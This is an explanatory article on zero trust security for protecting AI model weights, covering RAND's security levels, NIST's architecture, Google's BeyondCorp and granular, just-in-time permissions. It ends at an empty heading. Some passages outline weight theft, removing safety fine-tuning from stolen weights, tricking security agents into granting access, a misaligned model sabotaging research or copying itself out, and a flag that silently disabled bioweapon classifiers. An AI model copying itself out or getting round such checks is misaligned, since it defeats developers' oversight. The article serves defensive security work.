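# Zero trust control of access to AI model weights

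## What model weights are and who needs to reach them

Zero trust control of access to AI model weights is a set of security practices for protecting the file that contains a trained AI model. Zero trust comes from general computer security and means that a system checks each request for access against current evidence, without trusting it because of the network it comes from or who sent the previous request. For weights, the approach consists of narrow permissions, approval by more than one party, and cryptographic proof of which hardware and software is making the request. Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a nonprofit research organization in the United States.

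A chatbot's model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that combines them with what the user types. A training program, not an engineer, sets the weights by running enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting each number to improve the model's predictions. The finished weights are the product of the developer's spending on data, computing power and research, and with the accompanying code they are enough to run the model.

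A model with one trillion parameters, each taking up one byte, has one terabyte of weights, which fits on a single portable drive. File size depends mainly on the number of parameters and the numeric precision of each, according to *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of how model-serving software starts up. The same weights take four terabytes at four bytes per parameter and half a terabyte at four bits, and RAND warns that four-bit versions still perform decently. In 2024, RAND put the weights of some frontier models, the most capable of their time, at a terabyte or more. The test cases in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training methods, include a model with two trillion parameters.

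### Use and possession

Using a model means getting outputs from it, while possessing it means holding a readable copy of its weights. Customers of a commercial model can normally use it without possessing it. They send text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another, and receive text back. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a developer as saying that it offers its most capable models by API so that the weights and source code "remain controlled".

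People can do real harm by misusing a model through an API, but the developer can still log the queries, block some of them, suspend the account, retrain the model or switch it off. None of these measures work against a thief with a copy of the one-terabyte file, who can also run the model for very little money. In 2024, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated cost of under half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with an existing model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but RAND thinks a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of serving machines, adds that a competitor could serve or further train a stolen model at negligible cost.

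A thief can also get around the model's safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs on the developer's servers, and a thief can run the model without them. The developer builds others into the weights through safety fine-tuning, extra training that makes the model refuse certain requests. Anyone who can change the weights can train the refusals out, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights.

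A developer cannot take back a leaked copy of a model's weights. Deleting or patching the original has no effect on the copy, which works just as well. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as many do on purpose, guarding particular copies has no further value.

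Someone who can use a model but not reach its weights may still be able to copy it, at least in part. In distillation, they train a new model to imitate the existing model's answers. In model extraction, they work back from the answers to the parameters. RAND includes both among the ways to steal a model, though the experts it consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

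### Who reads the file

Security engineers call anything that can ask for access a principal, whether it is a person, a program, a machine or an AI agent. Five principals have business with the one-terabyte file or the machines around it:

- a researcher, who trains, tests and studies the model;
- an on-call engineer, who answers the alert when something breaks;
- a serving program, which loads the weights and produces answers for customers;
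- a cloud partner, the outside company whose data centers and chips the developer rents;
- an AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes and runs code for a member of staff.

Training puts readable weights on every machine involved, because the chips have to do arithmetic on them. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* describes training on up to 12,288 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of this arithmetic), four to a machine, with about 298 gigabytes of memory each. Four such chips could just hold the example's weights, but training splits a model into pieces, called shards, across far more of them. At the largest scale in the paper, 3,072 machines have part of a model in memory. The training program has to read the weights, but the researcher who designs the run does not need to see them.

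Crashes interrupt long training runs, so the training program regularly saves its state to disk as a checkpoint from which it can resume. A checkpoint can be much larger than the model. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), which describes the training of a model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reports a full checkpoint of 923 gigabytes, including the record the training program keeps for each parameter to decide its next adjustment. For serving and evaluation, the team exported the weights alone, at about 225 gigabytes. A thief who wants to run the model needs only the smaller file. The team saved the full checkpoint to the training machine's own disk, which took about 70 seconds, and accepted that it would lose the checkpoint if someone replaced the machine. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it leaves a complete copy of the model outside the central store.

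Copies of the weights pile up during a training run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 55 days of training on 60 machines, during which the data in shared storage grew from 450 to 963 terabytes, an increase large enough for about 500 copies of a one-terabyte file. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack vector. In the 55-day run, reloading checkpoints and datasets after a restart took 33 minutes on average. Expensive chips do no useful work during that time, so the on-call engineer is under pressure to fix things fast and often has administrator rights to do so. The engineer doesn't need to read the weights to restart a job, but administrator rights on an ordinary machine usually allow reading everything on it.

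Between jobs the weights sit in storage, where nobody needs a readable copy. At its second security level and above, RAND advises keeping them on servers and never on laptops. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights, and expected this to become less common.

Serving requires a program to load the whole weight file more often than any other step, and at the least convenient times. *FlashBoot* (2026), which presents a method for loading weights quickly, lists four occasions for loading: a first deployment, the return of a model that the operator had unloaded to free its chips, extra copies when demand rises, and recovery from a crash. *InstantInfer* (2026) adds updates to the weights and changes of configuration. In its measurements, a loaded model began to answer a typical request in 0.08 to 0.81 seconds, but when a model had to load first, loading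 made up at least 99.6 percent of the wait. The serving program therefore has to be able to fetch and read a full terabyte at any hour, and requiring a person to approve each load would delay customers.

The cloud partner matters most at this step too. According to *CloakLM*, training tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, while serving spreads over rented chips, shared data centers and distant sites, where the same weights stay in place through millions of requests. The partner's technicians maintain the buildings, networks and machines. They don't need readable weights for this work, but they work next to the hardware that holds the weights in memory. RAND also considers on-premises deployment, a stronger arrangement in which a separate organization runs the model on its own.

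Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The fine-tuning program reads the weights and writes a changed set, so each round creates another terabyte to protect, while the researcher mostly picks the data and looks at the results. Evaluation, which tests what a model can do, rarely requires the researcher to do more than send the model questions and score its answers.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its inner workings, which customers don't see. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists it with training, fine-tuning and inference (running the model to get outputs) as work for systems with direct access to the weights. RAND observed in 2024 that popular debugging and interpretability software gives its users full weight access. These researchers end up possessing the weights because their tools are designed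 that way, which makes it hard to reduce the number of people who hold them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorized people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The AI coding agent has no fixed place in this sequence because it works wherever its user works. It often runs under the user's own account, and if that account can read the checkpoint directory, so can the agent. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code might show restricted information to unauthorized users. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, as a distinct kind of insider that may sabotage research or try to copy itself out.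 For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank areas of work by importance, and rules for what AI agents may do came third.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report turned these worries into a framework others could debate. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and their co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and catalogued 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as unpatched software, weak passwords and badly configured storage. Others are rare outside espionage, such as bribing staff, planting a job candidate, reading data from stray signals from equipment, or staging an armed break-in. The team found that the vast majority of the vectors had been used in real attacks on digital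 systems of some kind.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector is for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that describes a system able to withstand it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions:

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough size of one operation |
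|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access |
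| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL3. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for access control. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Insiders include the researcher, the on-call engineer and, for practical purposes, an outsider who has taken over one of their accounts. RAND therefore adds approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code at SL3, and hardware-shielded processing at SL4.

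RAND defines SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that can "likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being. The scores behind the levels are rounded expert opinion, and the experts disagreed more about stronger attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop even the state attackers of SL4 and SL5, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers the levels as a means of calibration, not as a compliance standard. In 2026, RAND published more detailed SL3 controls, and Thiergart and colleagues published a draft SL5 standard. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some still well below that.

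### Keys, hashes, signatures and permissions

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a short secret number, can restore it. From SL2 upward, RAND asks for encryption of at least 256-bit strength, which means a key of at least 32 bytes. A thief who copies the encrypted terabyte without the key cannot use it, so the developer can concentrate on guarding the key, usually in a key management system, a service that stores keys and controls their release. Encryption protects weights in storage and on the way across a network, but it does not by itself protect them during computation, because ordinary chips need the decrypted numbers. Anyone who gets both the encrypted file and the key has possession of the weights.

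A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a hash function. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one of the trillion weights gives a different one. Nobody has a practical way to build a second file that matches the hash from a sound hash function. Under RAND's SL3, the developer keeps a hashed, read-only master copy, or "gold image", of the software around the weights and frequently compares the running software with it. A mismatch may come from a break-in or an honest mistake. A match proves only that the file equals the reference. Anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can also replace the reference can hide the change.

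To sign a file digitally, the signer uses two linked keys, one kept private and the other published. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the public key. The check fails if someone has altered the file or signed it with a different key. Thiergart and colleagues want a signature on all code that runs with direct access to the most sensitive weights. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved the file, but not that the file is safe or that only the rightful owner has the key. RAND's real cases include a 2023 press report about hackers hijacking Microsoft's signing keys.

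Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorization decides what that principal may do. A researcher might authenticate with a password and a hardware security key, a small device that proves its owner is present. At SL2, RAND asks for the hardware key check before each sensitive action, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. Programs and machines also authenticate, typically with cryptographic keys. Authorization might then let the researcher run an evaluation but refuse a request to copy the weights. If the researcher's permissions are too broad, they can copy all the weights even when authentication works perfectly. A serving program that is allowed to read the weights can also send them to the wrong place. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this gap in the control catalogue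 that Thiergart and colleagues build on, which treats where information may travel separately from who may access it.

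## What zero trust adds to ordinary access management

Identity and access management (IAM) systems record who or what each principal is and which permissions it has. Many companies assign permissions by role. An administrator puts the researcher in a role such as "interpretability staff", and every member of that role gets its permissions. Roles do not determine how far to trust the network, and companies long treated their internal networks as safe, so anyone who had signed in could move around with little further checking. Zero trust began as a criticism of that practice.

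### Where the idea came from

Security professionals generally trace the term "zero trust" to a 2010 report by John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, according to ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025). That report, *No More Chewy Centers*, compared the usual company network to a candy with a hard shell and a soft middle. An attacker who got past the outer defenses could reach everything inside, and some attackers were already inside.

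His main example was Philip Cummings, who worked in 1999 and 2000 on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. The job gave him the clients' passwords and subscription codes. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report, and he set up a laptop that downloaded reports automatically. The downloads went on until 2002, two years after he left. The bureaus never noticed the fraud, which came to light only when a customer, Ford Motor Credit, looked through its bills. The US government put the damage at about 30,000 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million.

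Kindervag proposed that companies stop dividing networks into trusted and untrusted parts. Instead, they would secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, give each user only the privileges the job needs, and inspect and log all traffic, including traffic between internal machines. He changed the security motto "trust but verify" to "verify and never trust". He credited the Jericho Forum, a group that had argued since 2004 against relying on a network's outer boundary.

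Google had meanwhile begun to rebuild its own systems on similar lines. According to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about the project, the work started after Operation Aurora, an attack in 2009. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward (2014) announced that Google was eliminating its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. Under this arrangement, employees have to pass the same checks in the office as in a café.

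*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google checks requests for access. Google keeps an inventory of its devices, which at the time took in about three million changes a day from more than 15 sources. A program uses the inventory to assign each device a trust tier, and each application has a minimum tier. When an employee opens an application, a gateway queries a central service, which allows or denies access based on the device's tier, the user's credentials and the access policy. A laptop missing some minor patches drops to a middle tier and loses access to certain applications. One missing a critical patch may reach only the repair service. Devices that can open more sensitive data get credentials that expire sooner, so their users have to prove more often that they are present.

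### NIST's definition and its parts

The US government's reference text is NIST's Special Publication 800-207, published in August 2020. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, narrowly limited decisions about each request on the assumption that an attacker has already compromised the network. They spell it out in seven tenets:

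1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. All communication needs protection, whichever network carries it.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that will do the task.
4. The decision follows a policy that takes in current facts about the requester, the software, the device and the circumstances.
5. The organization monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them by default.
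6. Authentication and authorization come before access, and the organization keeps re-evaluating them while access lasts.
7. The organization collects data about devices, traffic and requests and uses them to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal that an organization may not fully reach. Their definition refers to decisions on each request, but the third tenet grants access for a session and allows for a check made "sometime recently". This difference matters much more for weights than for a calendar, because one session may be long enough to read the whole terabyte.

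In a zero trust architecture, a policy decision point evaluates each request, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Within the decision point, a policy engine makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator carries it out by signaling the enforcement point to open or close a connection. These components communicate over a control plane, a channel separate from the one that carries the data, so that ordinary machines cannot reach them directly.

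Rose and colleagues call everything beyond the last enforcement point an implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers move around freely after one security check. A research cluster works the same way if anyone who has logged in can read the shared checkpoint directory. Zero trust moves the check as close to the resource as possible, which shrinks the zone behind it. This protects only copies of the weights that are behind a check, and a checkpoint on a training machine's own disk may not be. RAND therefore treats gathering all copies of the weights into a few controlled, monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other protections.

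The policy engine draws on several kinds of evidence:

- the request, including the software that made it;
- the record of users, programs and their privileges;
- the known and observed condition of the device;
- the requirements that the resource's owners have set;
- reports of current threats;
- logs of earlier activity.

The policy engine can combine evidence about a request in two ways. A criteria-based rule requires the request to meet every condition. Under a score-based rule, the engine adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. This adapts faster when circumstances change, but it also lets strong evidence on one point make up for weak evidence on another. Because leaked weights can't be recalled, there is a good case for making some conditions mandatory whatever the score, such as a fresh check of the researcher's hardware security key.

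The engine may also evaluate each request separately or take the requester's history into account. Rose and colleagues prefer using history and give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. An engine that uses history can raise an alert when the same account suddenly opens more than 100, which one that evaluates requests separately would miss because each request is permitted.

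### One request, two systems

Suppose the researcher wants to use an interpretability tool to find out how the one-terabyte model handles a certain kind of question. The tool has to read the weights. It runs on a research machine, and the researcher starts it from a company laptop at four in the afternoon.

In the NIST design, a program on the laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks the account, the latest sign-in and the researcher's privileges. It compares the laptop's operating system, patches and installed software with the inventory. It also checks whether the time and pattern of requests are normal for this researcher and whether any current threat report concerns the device. If the request passes, the administrator issues a credential for this session and instructs the gateway in front of the research machine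 to accept an encrypted connection from the laptop.

The researcher has now reached the tool but not the weights, because permission for one resource does not carry over to another. The tool must put its own request to the gateway in front of the weight store. Google Cloud, describing a system called BeyondProd that Google uses for its own servers, sets out how a request of this kind passes between programs. The calling program forwards a short-lived ticket that identifies the user. The receiving side then checks four things:

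- the caller has a valid certificate;
- the caller may make such requests and present such tickets;
- the ticket is genuine;
- the user it names may have the data.

If any check fails, the request fails. The certificate implies that the program runs on a machine that started up with verified system software, and that the program's code passed Google's release checks, which include review by a second engineer.

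Monitoring continues after the weights start transferring. The policy administrator can cut the connection when the job ends, the session times out, the researcher fails a repeat sign-in, or an alert arrives.

Under role-based IAM, the same request goes through far fewer checks. The researcher signed in that morning, perhaps with a hardware key, and received a token that identifies the account. The storage system looks up the account's role, checks that the role permits reading checkpoints, and returns the file. It would also return the file if the request came at three in the morning, from a laptop infected with malware, or from a copying program instead of the interpretability tool.

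| Question | Role-based IAM | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | Account and role | Account, plus how recently and how strongly the person signed in |
| Does this account have permission? | This settles the matter | This is the starting point |
| What condition is the device in? | No check | Inventory and monitoring data |
| What software is asking? | No check | List of approved programs; at Google, reviewed code on verified machines |
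| Why does the researcher need it? | No check | Not among NIST's inputs; Google's example adds a written reason |
| Is this a normal time and pattern? | No check | Clock and past behavior |
| Is there a current threat? | No check | Threat reports and logs |

Google Cloud's example policy for access to user data requires an administrator to give a business justification, but Rose and colleagues do not list purpose among the inputs to an access decision. A computer can check that a reason exists, or that it matches an open task in the company's records, but it cannot tell whether that is the researcher's real reason. A stated purpose mostly helps whoever reviews the logs, and the company can compare it with what the job did.

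Information about the device and software often comes from programs running on the machine being checked, and an attacker who controls that machine may be able to make those programs report that nothing is wrong. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it has loaded, is meant to address this weakness.

### Is ordinary IAM too weak for weights?

The argument for going further than ordinary IAM has four premises:

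1. People and programs hold permissions that they are not using.
2. Attackers steal credentials, and a stolen credential carries all of its owner's permissions.
3. Administrators can change or bypass the policy.
4. A single successful read of the weights is irreversible.

If all four are true, a company that relies on ordinary IAM leaves many routes to the weights open at any moment and has no remedy after someone uses one.

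**Unused permissions.** An unused permission does nothing for the company, but a thief can still use it. In the Cummings case, an extreme example, his clients' codes still worked two years after he had any legitimate reason to use them. But IAM does not require standing access, meaning permissions that stay in force whether or not anyone is using them. An administrator can give permissions an expiry date, and the credit bureaus could have changed their codes. Zero trust does not end standing access by itself either. The policy engine starts from stored access rules, which may be as broad and as old as any role, although Rose and colleagues advise assigning privileges to each principal individually instead of by role. The concern about unused permissions also doesn't apply to the serving program, which uses its permission at all hours. Where it does apply, it is a good reason to make permissions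 narrower and shorter, which a company can do under either system.

The premise that credentials can be stolen is the best supported. One of RAND's nine attack categories is compromised credentials, which covers tricking staff, cracking passwords, using exposed credentials and expanding access already gained. RAND's experts largely agreed on how feasible such attacks are. Kindervag pointed out that anyone can learn your password by putting a gun to your head.

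Zero trust makes a stolen password much less useful, because the thief also needs a device in good standing. It also makes it harder to use credentials copied from the device. In the system that Osborn and colleagues describe, each device has its own certificate. If the same certificate turns up on a machine with different hardware details, the system detects the conflict and lowers the trust tiers. However, Rose and colleagues accept that a thief who has both a researcher's credentials and their laptop may still get whatever the account can normally reach. Behavioral checks might catch the thief, but if the researcher loads the full model every week, one more load looks ordinary.

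Administrators can override policy under zero trust as well as under ordinary identity and access management (IAM). Rose and colleagues warn that any administrator who can configure the policy engine's rules may make unapproved changes or mistakes, and they recommend logging every change and making it subject to audit. This is reasonable for most company data, since an auditor who finds a bad change can undo it and limit the damage. It is a poor remedy for weights, which may have been copied out before the auditor finds the change. Requiring more than one person to approve a change before it takes effect deals with the problem more directly, but this is an addition to NIST's design, and an IAM system can have it too.

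Osborn and colleagues report that some Google services were hard to move to the company's new zero trust system and needed exemptions from its policy. Google gave each exemption an owner and an expiry date, which its software enforced. But the exemptions still made the system more complicated, and staff found it harder to work out why it had refused a request.

Neither copied model weights nor copied credit reports can be recalled, but the harm builds up differently. Cummings's partners took about 30,000 identities over roughly two years, so catching them after one year would have spared many of the victims. With weights, the theft of the first complete copy does nearly all the harm, so detecting it afterward does little to limit the damage.

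A single read of a terabyte still takes time, though. The transfer takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since it makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Continued checking during a session could stop the slow transfer partway, but it would have to be very quick to stop the fast one. Fast connections are normal inside a data center, where programs have to load whole models without keeping customers waiting.

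The premises make a strong case against deciding access to weights by role alone. They make a weaker case for zero trust as NIST describes it, because administrators can undermine both systems and an insider with valid credentials, a healthy laptop and a plausible job passes every check.

### Objections

A defender of IAM can reply that good commercial products already do all of this. Many offer conditional access, which lets an administrator write rules such as "allow this role, but only from a company laptop with current patches". NIST's own texts partly support the objection. Rose and colleagues include a version of zero trust built mainly on identity, in which the requester's privileges are the primary test and device and surroundings adjust the result. They also note that many organizations already have parts of a zero trust architecture. NIST and its partners built the working examples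 for *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) from commercially available technology. The terms "policy decision point" and "policy enforcement point" aren't new either, as they come from XACML, an older standard for access rules. KuppingerCole says in *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture* that splitting the decision point in two adds no value and may confuse people.

The objection is mostly right about the researcher's sign-in but less convincing about what happens afterward. If conditional access examines the laptop at sign-in and then issues a token that works for hours, a laptop infected with malware after sign-in keeps its access until the token expires. Some products do check again during the session, and those can fairly be called zero trust. Most access to weights also begins with a serving program rather than a person at a sign-in page, and that program needs the kind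 of checks on code and machines that Google Cloud describes. A company with excellent conditional access for its staff can still let any program with the right key read the model.

Another objection is that zero trust concentrates trust in the policy engine, the policy administrator and the identity provider (the service that confirms who has signed in) rather than eliminating it, as Rose and colleagues acknowledge. Resources can communicate only with the approval of the policy components, so an attacker who takes over the policy administrator can open connections that the policy forbids, and one who knocks it offline can halt the organization's work. The engine also needs accurate records, and it cannot decide whether to allow a connection without enough information about the user or resource. At Google, typing mistakes in the device inventory cut employees' machines off from company systems.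 An attacker who can only read the rules still learns which accounts can reach the most valuable resources.

RAND has a separate category for attacks that undermine the access control system itself. It covers flaws in the system's code or encryption, deliberate backdoors, and theft of the secrets on which a protocol depends. The hijacking of Microsoft's signing keys belongs in this category. Automation adds another way to attack the system. In 2020, Rose and colleagues noted that companies were already using software agents to manage security. Such agents might need to show weaker proof of identity than a human administrator, they wrote, and an attacker might trick one into granting access. They called the question of how these agents should authenticate themselves "an open issue". An AI coding agent with permission to edit access rules would be one such agent.

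Zero trust relies on a few components, such as the policy engine that decides access requests, and these are easier to defend than a whole network. A security team can put the policy engine on a separate channel, restrict who may configure it, record every change and test it thoroughly, but no team can do this for every laptop and server in a company. However, a successful attack on the engine achieves more than an attack on any single laptop would, so it is unwise to let the engine's approval alone be enough to grant access to weights. If a separate system holds the decryption key and runs its own checks before releasing it, an attacker has to defeat both.

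Google (2019) wrote that eliminating privileged internal networks would be ideal, but that some will probably always be necessary for network maintenance and emergency access during outages. Network boundaries also remain useful. Google Cloud filters traffic at the edge of its network, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes strictly partitioned facilities with one-way data links for protecting models at SL5. An isolated network is compatible with zero trust as long as coming from inside it does not count toward a request's approval.

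The last objection is that the label "zero trust" is vague. It can describe an architecture, a purchase or an aspiration, so you learn little from a company's claim to have it. Kindervag presented it as a way of thinking, not a project. Rose and colleagues call it a set of principles rather than a single architecture, and they list the lack of common terms for design, planning and procurement among the obstacles to adopting it. Vendors therefore have wide latitude in what they call zero trust.

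A developer's claim to use zero trust is a little more informative if it includes a maturity stage. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US government body, has a zero trust maturity model with four stages. RAND assigns "Traditional" to security level SL1, "Initial" to SL2, "Advanced" to SL3 and "Optimal" to SL4, so even the SL1 benchmark, which should stop only amateurs, has an entry for zero trust architecture. For weights, it is more useful to ask a developer where the enforcement point sits in relation to the file, which evidence it examines, how old that evidence may be, and what happens to a transfer in progress when the evidence changes.

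### Differences of kind and of degree

In role-based IAM, an access decision depends on the account and its stored permissions, so the answer stays the same until an administrator edits the record. A zero trust decision also depends on the current condition of the device, the software and the surroundings. If one of these changes, a researcher who was granted access at four o'clock can be refused at five, even though their permissions are the same.

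Zero trust also changes how programs prove their identity. Role-based IAM usually gives a program an account much like a person's, and anything that obtains the account's key can impersonate the program. A system like BeyondProd ties a program's identity to reviewed code running on a verified machine. This matters more for weights than for most company data because most reads of weights come from programs.

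Compared with IAM that has well-configured conditional access, zero trust mostly checks more often, uses more evidence, grants access to less with each approval and makes approvals expire sooner. These differences can still be decisive, because an hourly check is unlikely to interrupt a copy that takes 80 seconds.

Zero trust and ordinary access management both fail if the identity records are wrong or the people who administer them are dishonest. Neither can take the weights back once it has let a researcher read them.

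## Granular authorization: permission to use a model without holding its weights

"Access to model weights" can mean anything from asking a model a question to copying the weight file. RAND recommends encrypting weights and restricting them by role and privilege so that only authorized staff can reach them. Such a rule determines who can reach the weights but not what they may do afterward. Granular authorization grants each action separately, so most people who work with a model can do their jobs without ever holding a readable copy of its weights.

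### The actions inside "access"

| Action | What the principal does | Does the principal need a readable copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Sends text and receives answers | No, the serving program holds it |
| Evaluate | Sends many test questions, sometimes with safety filters off, and scores the answers | No |
| Fine-tune | Supplies training data and gets the use of a changed model | No, but the training program does |
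| Read activations | Records the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer | No, but the recording tool does |
| Load for serving | Puts the weights into the chips' memory to answer customers | Yes |
| Copy | Makes another stored file inside the developer's systems | No, a storage system can duplicate an encrypted file |
| Export | Moves a file out of the developer's systems | No, an encrypted file can travel too |
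| Decrypt | Turns the encrypted file into readable numbers | Yes |
| Delete | Destroys a copy or the key to it | No |
| Change the policy | Edits the rules for all the other actions | No |

Only loading and decrypting always leave readable weights with whoever performs them, and programs can do both without a person seeing the weights. A principal that can copy or export the weights can steal them if it can also decrypt them. Some storage services automatically decrypt files for any account with permission to read them, so permission to read is also permission to decrypt. A developer who wants to separate the two permissions has to control decryption outside the storage service.

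Querying and evaluating a model involve the same kind of request to the serving program, but they should have separate permissions. Testers, unlike customers, may need to ask dangerous questions on purpose and see what the model would answer without its filters.

Deletion and tampering do a different kind of harm, since the developer loses the model or ends up running an altered one. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) recommends storing weights securely to protect their confidentiality, integrity and availability as needed. RAND's list recommends regular backups, which help against deletion, but each backup needs the same rules as the original.

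### Rules about attributes

An administrator can express all of this with roles, but the number of roles grows quickly. A developer with 20 models, four purposes for each (serving, evaluation, fine-tuning and research) and the ten actions above has 800 combinations to assign. Administrators under time pressure tend to merge these into a few broad roles, so a researcher who needed to run one evaluation can also copy every checkpoint.

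Attribute-based access control replaces the long list of roles with rules that compare properties of the principal, the resource, the action and the circumstances. A rule for evaluations might allow a request if the action is "evaluate", the researcher's project matches the model's project label, the laptop is managed and the project has not ended. This one rule covers all 20 models. When the researcher moves to another team, the project record changes and the researcher loses the permission without anyone having to remove a role.

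The rule works only if the labels are correct. Anyone who can edit a label can change the outcome without changing the policy, and a wrong label can go unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a failure at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic has classifiers that block help with biological weapons. A flag intended only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have caught. From May 2025 to April 2026, this applied to all traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

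Anthropic later ran another model over everything the contractors had typed in that period, and it rated 1,197 transcripts high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The wrong attribute seems to have done little damage, but it had turned off a safeguard for eleven months, along with the record that it was off. Computing such attributes from an independent record, such as the employer listed for the account, is safer than accepting a flag sent with the request.

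### Identities for programs, and credentials that expire

A program can't tap a hardware security key, so developers used to give it a long-lived secret, typically a password in a configuration file, where an intruder might find it.

Workload identity removes the need for a stored secret. The cluster software that starts the serving program reports the program and its machine to an identity service. The service checks this report against its records and issues a certificate or token that names the program and expires after, say, an hour. The program presents this credential when it requests weights and renews it until the program stops.

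An attacker who runs their own code inside the serving program still receives the program's identity, with fresh credentials for as long as they stay. Workload identity therefore works best with controls on what code may run, such as Google's code review or software signing.

Anthropic also sets short time limits on people's access. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that privileged cloud identities have to authenticate again every hour, and that only approved, company-managed devices can sign in to systems containing weights. An hourly limit would interrupt a thief copying the one-terabyte file at one gigabit per second, but not one copying it at 100 gigabits per second.

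Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved network locations, so that a stolen token won't work from the attacker's own machines.

### Access for one task

Just-in-time access applies the same idea to permissions. An on-call engineer has no special rights by default. When something breaks, the engineer requests a specific permission on a specific machine, gives a reason and a duration, and confirms with a hardware key. Once a colleague or an automatic rule approves the request, the system grants the permission, logs it, and removes it when the time is up.

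Anthropic (2026) lists granular authorization among the planned safeguards it published in October 2024 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. The plan was to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights and instead grant temporary access with only the permissions needed. Each grant would need a prompt on a hardware device, a written justification and an employee's approval. The plan also included fake model weights as bait for intruders. Bait works better when permissions are narrow, because no one has an ordinary reason to open a weight file, so any attempt is suspicious.

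If 40 engineers have standing administrator rights, there are 6,720 account-hours a week (40 accounts for 168 hours each) in which a stolen account is immediately useful. If the same team instead needs ten one-hour grants a week, the total falls to ten account-hours.

This overstates the benefit, because all 40 engineers can still request access, and a thief who controls one of their accounts needs only a believable reason and an approver who doesn't look closely. According to Anthropic's April 2026 assessment, the company's current protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request time-limited access. Just-in-time access therefore protects well against a thief who finds an idle credential, but much less well against an engineer who has decided to steal.

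Granting access on request complicates RAND's debate about cutting the number of authorized people to the low tens. A company could truthfully report that nobody currently has access while hundreds of people could get it within minutes. The number of people eligible to request access is therefore more useful than the number who have it at a given moment.

### Envelope encryption

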